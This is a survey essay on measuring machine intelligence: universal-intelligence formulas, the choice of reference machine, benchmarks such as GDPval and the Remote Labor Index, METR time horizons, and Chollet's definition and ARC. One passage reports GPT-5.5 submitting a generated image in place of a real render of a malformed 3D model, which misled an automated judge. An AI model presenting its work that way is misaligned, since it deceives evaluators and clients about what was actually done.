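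We can replace $K$ with something computable. Leonid Levin's measure, $Kt$, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length (Insa Cabrera, Hernandez Orallo and colleagues, 2012, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*). A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps then counts as 30, and one that runs for $2^{60}$ steps counts as 80, so the search for the best program can stop at some point. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test uses this measure to grade questions like those in IQ tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has complexity 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g, has complexity 12. Legg and Hutter say the C-test gave reasonable results with people, but they object that it only tests prediction. The answers never change what comes next, whereas actions in most of life do.

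In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating $K$ by generating programs from random bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 attempts and an 11-bit one half as often, so short programs automatically get more weight. Each program is an environment, and an agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The programs are in BF, a language with eight instructions, to which they added one for randomness. They stopped any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, but about 90% stayed within that limit. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

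In these tests, more sophisticated learning programs generally scored higher than simpler ones. That is encouraging, but a limit of 1,000 steps excludes any environment that needs much computation, such as a strong chess opponent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform in complex environments.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in 2010 that was meant to work for machines, animals and even extraterrestrials. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, gave a prototype to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Like the table-learner, Q-learning keeps a record of how well each action has worked. The environments had three to nine states, with rewards and punishments moving among them along a fixed path, and the people did no better than the algorithm.

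This result could mean that humans have little universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter half suspected. More likely, a world with nine states gives humans little chance to show their ability, just as an adult and a six-year-old might tie at noughts and crosses. But the formula favours small, abstract worlds, so the result is a reason to ask whether the formula weights tasks well.

### How much simple environments count

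An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one of complexity 100 about $10^{-30}$. Perfect play in the second would add less to an agent's score than a barely measurable improvement in the first. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that a lucky early choice in a simple environment may count for more than skilful play in a very difficult one.

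Hibbard also argues that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs here are questions. An agent looking for a program that explains its observations should prefer a short one. But a longer program usually poses a harder question, and an examiner would normally give more marks for that. Hibbard concedes that weights can't keep increasing with program length, because if there are infinitely many environments and their weights have a finite sum, the weights must approach zero.

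Complex environments matter more as a group than the figure of $10^{-30}$ suggests, because that is the weight of a single environment, and the number of environments with a given complexity grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink. An agent can therefore raise its score noticeably by being good at most complex tasks, though being good at any particular one adds almost nothing. This is arguably how a measure of general intelligence should work. Still, almost all of the weight is on some finite number of environments, and large differences in ability on the rest hardly affect the score.

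Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposes a measure that gives more credit for harder opponents. The agent plays a guessing game. In each round, the agent and its opponent both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. The opponents are machines with a limited number of internal states. An agent's intelligence is the largest number $m$ such that it eventually stops making mistakes against every opponent with up to $m$ states. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needed less time ranks higher.

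For any level, some agent can reach it by simulating every opponent with up to $m$ states, ruling out those that don't match what it has seen, and copying the first one left on the list. No finite agent can reach every level, so the scale has no maximum. Hibbard contrasts this with the test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which uses a finite number of environments and so can't distinguish between agents above some level.

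But this agent only works through a list, and it reaches higher levels by having more memory. Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important part of what he measures. The measure is also very sensitive to single failures. Only four opponents have one state, and an agent that can't predict one of them scores 0, even if it predicts every other opponent. Hibbard's version for unlimited computers ranks agents by how quickly the running times of the opponents they defeat can grow. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) calls his way of measuring that growth somewhat arbitrary and surveys several others.

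### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Legg and Veness note that a reference machine like Lisp would favour environments that lists can describe compactly, whereas one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Universal intelligence is therefore a family of measures, one for each reference machine.

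Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but point out that the effect on $K$ is limited. If a program of $c$ bits lets the new machine imitate the old one, no environment's complexity can rise by more than $c$ bits. But a rise of $c$ bits divides an environment's weight by $2^c$, so even a 20-bit translation program could reduce the weight to about a millionth of what it was.

Hibbard proved that the choice of machine can make almost any single task decisive. We can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces an environment we choose, and every other working program starts with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and we can make the total weight of all the others as small as we like. If we choose chess, Deep Blue scores close to 1/2 and the table-learner close to 0, which reverses the earlier ranking.

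*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has the same problem, using a slightly different version of the measure with discounted rewards. The argument starts from the fact that we can mix any computable environment into the existing weights by scaling them all down and giving that environment some of the weight this frees. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as legitimate as the old one.

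Leike and Hutter then mix in a dogmatic environment, which enforces any chosen rule of behaviour that a program could follow, such as "do nothing". This environment behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments until the agent breaks the rule, and from then on the agent gets no reward. They give the dogmatic environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the original weights by $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

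Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An AIXI with these weights is about 99% sure that it is in the dogmatic environment. Disobeying would earn nothing in that environment and at most the full reward of 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the dogmatic environment and the original mixture predict exactly the same observations while the agent obeys.

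Leike and Hutter apply this to guessing a sequence of 0s and 1s. If the dogma is a rule that gets every third digit right, AIXI follows it and does worse than a coin flip. An agent that considers only the next reward is an exception, because threats about the future don't affect it.

If the dogma is a rule that does terribly under the original weights, an AIXI that believes in it scores close to the minimum under those weights, although it is the ideal agent under its own weights. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and give nearly all the measure's weight to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Any computable rule, even "do nothing", comes as close as we like to the maximum score under some choice of weights.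 With the right dogma, the best possible agent behaves almost exactly like that rule, so the rule scores almost as well as the best agent.

We can't avoid choosing weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as its rivals in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice at that point and punishes the other's.

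Odd weights do much less harm to prediction than to action. A predictor with odd weights makes only a limited number of additional mistakes on a computable sequence of digits, because it sees each digit whatever it predicted and gradually corrects itself. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so if it is wrong about an action it never tries, it may never find out.

### Would a natural machine help?

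Only someone trying to break the measure would choose a machine like this. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and they expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that powerful agents will score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice would probably help an ordinary AIXI whose usual first action leads to disaster, since it could learn after a few trials to start differently. It wouldn't necessarily help a dogmatic AIXI, which has no reason to try other actions during practice either.

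Finding a machine that is natural in a precise sense has proved difficult. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another, with a simulation being more likely if its translation program is shorter. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines to learn which ones are favoured in the long run, but none exists.

Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would still have to choose the standard. The requirement also excludes less than we might hope. With $\varepsilon$ at 1/1,000, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only 10 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes more, but the part due to the dogma is mostly the length of its rule, which is very short when the rule is "do nothing".

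A sensible choice of machine still helps by ruling out the extreme cases. An ordinary programming language, for example, doesn't contain a one-bit program for chess. But the problem we had with A and B remains. An agent that is good with lists could rank above an agent that is good with logical rules on one reasonable machine and below it on another, and the mathematics doesn't favour either machine. In that sense, weighting by simplicity turns the choice of tasks into a less visible choice of programming language.

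### Weighting environments by how likely they are

If every weighting favours some agents, we might prefer one that favours agents suited to the world we live in. Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" does this by replacing the simplicity weights with probabilities. It also separates goals from environments, so that a kitchen can be a place to cook in or a place to clean. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives the formula as

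$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of an environment, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V$ is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal during the period $T$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the length of the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't, as when the goal is gardening and the period is thirty seconds.

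Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any general intelligence with limited resources will have structures that reflect the tasks and environments it was made for. On this view, it is unfair to judge such a system by its average performance over all computable worlds, because it will encounter almost none of them.

Others keep the original formula but reach a similar position. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests measuring the complexity of environments relative to knowledge about the world, so that an environment counts as simple if it is easy to describe to someone who already has that knowledge. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, and remark that a sufficiently realistic one would turn the measure into a simulation of reality. Hibbard recommends an ordinary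 programming language that works with numbers, because numbers describe most of the physical world.

These proposals make the scores more relevant to us, but we lose the single scale for all agents. A dog may do better in the environments dogs usually meet than a person does in the environments people usually meet, but that doesn't show which is more intelligent. If we test both on the same environments, we have to decide whose to use.

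*The General Theory of General Intelligence* also defines a measure of breadth, which is how evenly an agent's success is spread across situations. It uses entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If we ignore resources and weight arithmetic, chess and conversation equally, A's breadth is 1.37 bits and B's is 1.52, out of a possible 1.58. B is broader, although A has the higher average. A system that scored 0.01 on all three tasks would have the maximum breadth, so breadth is only useful alongside a measure of how well the system does.

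To use Goertzel's definition, we have to find out how likely each environment is. The obvious method is to observe what people or machines actually do and count how often each situation comes up. But this would give almost no weight to escaping from a burning building, because very few people ever have to do it. We could increase the weight of that goal, but the weights would then reflect how much the outcome matters as well as what an agent is likely to meet.

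## Weighting tasks by what people care about

The labour market already puts a price on many tasks, so it is a natural source of weights. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The "employment test", which Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Other researchers start from the tests psychologists give people, or from how long a task takes a person. Each of these approaches gives a list of tasks short enough to test a system on.

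### Paid work

The word "most" in the charter doesn't specify how to weight different kinds of work. Imagine an economy of ninety cleaners who each earn 1 and ten surgeons who each earn 20. A machine that outperforms only the cleaners covers 90% of the jobs but 31% of the wages, so it is an AGI if "most" means most jobs but not if it means most wages. The opposite is true of a machine that outperforms only the surgeons, who hold 10% of the jobs but earn 69% of the wages.

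Weighting tasks by pay also involves a judgement about what matters. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that calling something intelligent both describes and evaluates it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having. The charter's definition treats unpaid work as less valuable, so looking after a child would count when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that definitions involve such judgements, but want people to make them openly because others can reasonably disagree. That seems right about the choice of tasks, but how well a system does at the chosen tasks is a matter of fact.

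*A Definition of AGI* objects to using economic value to define AGI because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This is a sound objection to defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they considered a threshold of $100 billion. It doesn't apply to the charter's definition, because an iPhone can't do most jobs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests models on paid work. Its tasks come from the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience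 wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupations compared unlabeled results from the models and a human expert. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time.

Wages determine which occupations are included, but not how much each one counts. The subset has five tasks for each occupation, so an occupation with millions of workers has the same weight as a much smaller one.

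Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from individual projects to represent freelance work done over the internet. They bought finished projects from freelancers, including the brief, the input files and the professional's own result. They began with 550 projects from 358 people on the platform Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, games and data analysis. Three people judge each AI agent's result, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

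In October 2025, two tests of paid computer work had similar pass marks, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. Different systems got the best scores, but GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were evaluated on both tests, and none of them passed more than 2.1% of the RLI. The tasks explain much of the gap. A GDPval task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the prompt includes all the necessary context. An RLI project takes 29 hours on average, and many projects require 3D models, video or sound. Depending on the test, there was good evidence that month that AI could match professionals about half the time or almost never.

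The weights matter within the RLI too. Mazeika and colleagues add up what each agent would have earned if clients had paid it the professional's fee for every project it completed. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of $143,991, so weighting projects by price cuts its score from 2.5% to 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but would have earned less, $858 against $1,180. The median project cost $200 and the most expensive cost over $10,000, so the most expensive project counts more than fifty times as much as a median one.

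Scores on the RLI have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November, according to results released with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the choice of tasks still matters as much as it did. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), notes that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If one system had both scores and needed a weighted average of 50% to pass, it would fail on freelance work alone but pass once mathematics had a weight of 17%.

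### Tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* weights abilities instead of jobs. Its tasks represent what a well-educated adult can do. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Those tests may not group the same way for machines. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory and gives each 10 points out of 100.

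| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Definition of AGI* weights the domains equally to favour breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. If the three school subjects at the top of the table get 20% each and the other seven domains share the remaining 40%, GPT-5 scores 74%. It scores 97% with all the weight on the school subjects, and zero with all of it on storing new memories. However, no weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well in every domain.

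The total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 while being unable to remember anything new, which would make it far less useful than you would expect from its score, so *A Definition of AGI* recommends reporting all ten scores. GPT-5 scored 57% on this battery but completed only 1.7% of the RLI, or four projects, in the same month. This is partly because a battery averages abilities, while a project usually needs several of them at once. An agent that can't check a 3D model by looking at it loses a few points for vision, but it may fail every architecture project. Mazeika and colleagues report that many of the failures they saw were of this kind, especially in architecture, games and web development.

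The two tests also treat workarounds differently. Language models can make up for a lack of long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text in view, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. *A Definition of AGI* calls these "capability contortions" and tests each ability separately so that one can't compensate for another. The RLI judges don't care how an agent produced a floor plan as long as a client would accept it. The RLI is closer to a purely success-based definition, whereas the battery's idea of intelligence is partly based on how human minds work. If the workarounds are good enough for weeks of accumulated work, it is hard to see why the missing human ability should matter. *A Definition of AGI* predicts that they will break down at that scale, which longer projects can test.

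### Levels

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by depth and breadth in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Depth is a system's rank among skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level.

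Percentiles provide a way to compare results on tasks as different as chess and translation, which the argument between LeCun and Hassabis lacked. But a percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. A good club player might be in the 99th percentile of everyone who knows the rules of chess and the 60th percentile of people who enter tournaments. The choice of which adults count as skilled can therefore move a system up or down a level.

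The tasks are supposed to stand for what people value, including things without a price, so Morris and colleagues reject definitions based on economic value alone. They also leave out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that they don't explain why. Physical tasks are no harder to score. For example, it is easy to mark a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" also raises the same problem as "most economically valuable work", since someone must still choose the tasks and their weights. The levels describe a result clearly only after those choices are made.

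### How long a task takes a person

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using tasks that came mostly from software engineering and related fields. They timed people on these tasks, ran AI models on them, and fitted a curve of this form to each model's results:

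$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do a task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

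Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and $\beta$ is 1. It succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can give it tasks of up to two hours. If $\beta$ were 2, the horizon would still be eight hours, but that limit would be four hours.

If we use a horizon instead of an average, we don't have to decide how much short tasks should count compared with long ones. Doubling the number of short tasks in the test would raise the model's average score, but its horizon would stay about the same as long as the curve fits well. We still have to decide which one-hour tasks to use, because an hour of debugging and an hour of transcribing music may be very different for a machine.

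When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI's projects by how long they had taken the professionals, success stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, though the Center had expected it to fall. Models still fail at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which are quick for a professional, but can take minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. When success is flat, $\beta$ is close to zero and the horizon has no useful meaning. Time is a good guide to difficulty in programming, so the horizon is a reasonable summary of how well a model programs, but not of how well it handles work in general.

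### Sampling error and bias

A score on 240 projects is only an estimate. If a system would succeed at a share $p$ of all projects of a certain kind, and we test it on $n$ of them at random, its score will typically be off by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 41.3% on 240 projects, this standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 35% and 48%. The 2.5% score in October 2025 came from completing six projects, and its range is roughly 1% to 5%. Luck in the choice of projects can't explain the rise between these scores, but it could easily explain the order of the agents in 2025, when Manus completed six projects and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each.

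Grading the same tasks many times helps less than it seems to. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three results per task from each model and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. This reduces the effect of an unlucky attempt or a harsh grader, but there are still only 220 tasks, and the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 3.4 points.

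More tasks would reduce sampling error but not bias, which arises when the tasks in a test differ systematically from the ones they stand for. Researchers choose tasks they can score. Upwork divides its work into 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of them at the start. They excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation. They also left out projects that involve working with a client, such as tutoring, or in a team. The final set covers 23 categories.

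Suppose each of the 64 categories had the same amount of work. A system that succeeds at 41.3% of the work in 23 of them, and at an unknown share in the 41 missing ones, could have an overall success rate anywhere between 15% and 79%. Testing it on more projects from the same 23 categories would not narrow that range.

The real figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is hard to say which way the bias goes. Companies can most easily train models on tasks with a clear score, so models may well be worse at the work that tests leave out. In GDPval, the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some context from the prompts, which gives this some support because people at work often have to find the context themselves. But the RLI also excludes back-end development, because judges couldn't easily evaluate it on their web platform, and programming is one of the things current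 models do best.

Mazeika and colleagues point out that projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) take about as long, on average, as a random sample of Upwork jobs. But longer RLI projects aren't harder for AI, so the similar length doesn't show that RLI projects are as hard for AI as typical Upwork jobs.

Judges can also introduce errors. The RLI's judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every result the judges had passed, which is better evidence for the early scores. They expect agreement among the judges to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

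Replacing the human judges with a machine causes a larger problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed 3% of earlier models' work, as human judges had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, although human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. To spot this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still weak at. The automated judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

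The test conditions also changed. For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. It allowed $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others. This is a sensible way to find out what the models can do, but some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better tools and bigger budgets.

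### Small changes in the task distribution

Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors because a claim about AGI needs a stated task distribution. This is a fair criticism of a prediction that gives only a date, but a prediction that some model will pass 80% of the RLI by 2028 is clear.

Majumdar's framework also lets people specify a class of distributions instead of a single one. If a system scored at least 90% on each of GDPval, the RLI and the battery of mental tests, it would score at least 90% on every weighted average of the three. People who disagreed about how much paid work should count could still agree that the system was very capable.

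To measure the small changes of distribution that he thinks can overturn a verdict, Majumdar uses total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, $\mu$ and $\nu$, give to any one set of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score under the two distributions can't differ by more than this distance:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[s]\right|\le d_{TV}(\mu,\nu).$$

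Moving 1% of the weight between tasks could lower an average of 0.80 to 0.79 at worst, so small changes in the weights have little effect on expected success.

Changing the task weights can flip a pass-or-fail verdict, and Majumdar's definition of AGI includes several such tests. One requires the system to reach a pass mark on all but a small share of tasks. Suppose the limit is 10% and a system fails on 4%. Moving 5% of the weight onto tasks it fails would raise its failure share to 9% at most, so it would still qualify. Disqualifying it would require moving more than 6%. If it already failed on 9.9%, moving 0.2% would be enough. Small changes in the weights can therefore flip the verdict only for systems close to the limit.

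Majumdar also argues that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether a system qualifies under every possible distribution. This, too, is a problem for systems near the threshold. Testing a system on 240 projects won't reveal whether its overall failure rate is 9.99% or 10.01%, but it is more than enough to distinguish the best agent of October 2025 from the best of November 2026.

Changes that affect every task slightly can change the average more. Suppose all the clients in the RLI had worded their briefs slightly differently. Under total variation, a reworded brief counts as a completely different task, so the distance between the old and new distributions is 1, the maximum. The inequality then allows the average to change by any amount. Whether it does change depends on the system. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues added general instructions to GPT-5's prompts, telling it to check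 its work and look at its documents as images. This raised its success rate against the experts by five points and got rid of black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

Wasserstein distance is a better measure of such changes because it accounts for how far each task has to move. If rewording a brief moves it only a little, the distance stays small. The average score then stays about the same if similar tasks have similar scores, which isn't guaranteed. For example, removing one measurement from a brief changes it very little but may make it impossible to complete.

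Majumdar's definition deals with this by requiring robustness, meaning that each permitted change to the tasks may make the system noticeably worse on only a small share of them. He then argues that a system fails this requirement if a change makes it worse on any share above zero, but that follows only if the permitted share is zero. If the limit is 5% and rewording the tasks makes the system worse on 1% of them, it meets the requirement. We therefore have to test how robust a system is. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rephrasing test questions for this purpose, partly because companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests. Mazeika and colleagues guard against the same problem by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private.

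## Whether intelligence is success or the ability to learn

Keeping test questions private stops a system from memorising the answers, but a good score may still be due more to the system's developers than to the system itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on unlimited data. He concludes that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system gains new skills.

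His simplest example is a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the response saved with it. With enough examples it can play any video game extremely well, but more examples never make it better at situations unlike the stored ones. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

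Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a human but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program, however, may owe its strength entirely to its programmers.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, and adjusts it for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

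The scope is the set of tasks that a system can learn and that somebody values. Each task has a weight, and Chollet accepts that the weights are subjective. He recommends using tasks that matter to humans, because he thinks human intelligence is broad but far from universal. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet's definition therefore needs a task distribution as much as a success-based definition does.

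Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts learning. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let $L$ be the learner before training. Then

$$P=\frac{K(S)-K(S\mid L)}{K(S)},$$

where $K(S)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $S$, and $K(S\mid L)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of $L$. If the learner already contains the whole solution, $P$ is about 1. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.

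Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Suppose a fast learner masters a task in ten lessons and a slow learner needs a hundred. If both take all hundred, the last ninety count as experience only for the slow learner.

Generalisation difficulty, $D$, is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained learner and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". A very simple rule, "true if the number is above 0", fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one is longer but gets −0.1 right.

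Putting these together gives

$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{D}{P+E}\right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the pass mark and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training $C$ that gets the system to the pass mark, and $p_C$ is the probability of each course. Suppose two systems always reach the pass mark on a task with $D=0.4$, and both start with $P=0.2$. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.6, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first is more intelligent. A system that could do the task from the start scores about zero on it, because $D$ is close to zero.

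Chollet offers the formula mainly to guide research, not as the one true definition, so it isn't a serious objection that nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Two of the formula's consequences are harder to accept. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on new cases, $D$ is zero and the system gets no credit for finding that rule. But finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, and it is much of what we admire in scientists. Also, $K$ ignores running time. A very short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. Anyone who knows the rules already has nearly all of the shortest solution, so the formula implies that they have almost nothing left to learn about chess.

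### Memorising and learning

Chollet's basic complaint doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. M has memorised the answers to 90 of them and can't learn anything. N has memorised none but can learn any task, failing the first nine tries and succeeding from the tenth on. If only the last permitted try counts, their average scores are as follows.

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 test tasks, one try each | 0.90 | 0 |
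| The 100 test tasks, ten tries each | 0.90 | 1 |
| New tasks, one try each | 0 | 0 |
| New tasks, ten tries each | 0 | 1 |

M is ahead only when the tasks are familiar and there is no time to learn. New tasks remove M's advantage, but N also needs several tries to show what it can do.

This suggests a reply to Chollet. If the tasks in the distribution are new and each allows time to learn, expected success already measures learning. Varying the number of tries also measures how fast a system learns. A system that needs only five tries would beat N on a five-try test and tie with it on a ten-try test. If every try counts instead of only the last, slow learning directly lowers the score. Over 50 tries at each of the original tasks, N averages 0.82 and stays behind M, but over 100 tries N averages 0.91 and overtakes M.

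Legg and Hutter take this position when they discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do far more. They think the disagreement is about time. Immediate success may only reflect experience, and eventual success may only require endless trial and error, so they treat intelligence as the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Their measure penalises slow learning. They also favour "dynamic" tests, which give feedback after each attempt, because a single score may underrate someone who learns well but has had little schooling. These tests are expensive to give to people, but a computer can give them to machines.

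Suppose an adult learns a new card game in three rounds because she knows twenty others, while a child needs six. Under Chollet's definition, the adult's knowledge counts as priors, so the child could be more intelligent. That seems right if we want to know who has more natural talent for learning. But what the adult already knows matters if we want to know who will cope better with the next unfamiliar problem.

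The reply depends on who the tasks are new to. Chollet requires that neither the system nor its developers know them in advance, since a developer who knows the tasks can prepare the system for them. The reply also depends on how new the tasks are. If they were the old tasks with different names, a slightly more flexible version of M could pass them from memory.

### A machine that stores every reply

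The look-up table machine, which Ned Block described in 1981, relies entirely on memorised replies. It stores a sensible reply for every point in every conversation a judge could have with it. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table would need about $10^{90}$ entries to cover 30 turns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

New tasks wouldn't expose the machine, because each entry in its table depends on the whole conversation so far. If the judge explains a new game halfway through, the machine has a stored reply that suits someone who has just learned the game. A large enough table can get as close as we like to the highest possible universal intelligence, because almost all of the weight is on a finite number of environments, and almost all of the reward in each comes in a finite number of rounds.

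Legg and Hutter accept this result, since they judge agents only by what they achieve. The table scores about zero on Chollet's formula, because all its abilities were built in. Most people would probably agree with Chollet that any intelligence here belongs to whoever wrote the replies. Block's case is therefore a good argument that "intelligent" doesn't simply mean "successful". It matters much less for testing real systems, because any physically possible machine can store only a tiny fraction of these replies, so one that succeeds at enough new tasks must be working out most of its replies.

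### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition. In each puzzle of the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule such as completing a symmetrical pattern turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get every square right. Every puzzle is different, and none requires language or schooling. They rely only on what Chollet considers "core knowledge", which people have from birth or soon after: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

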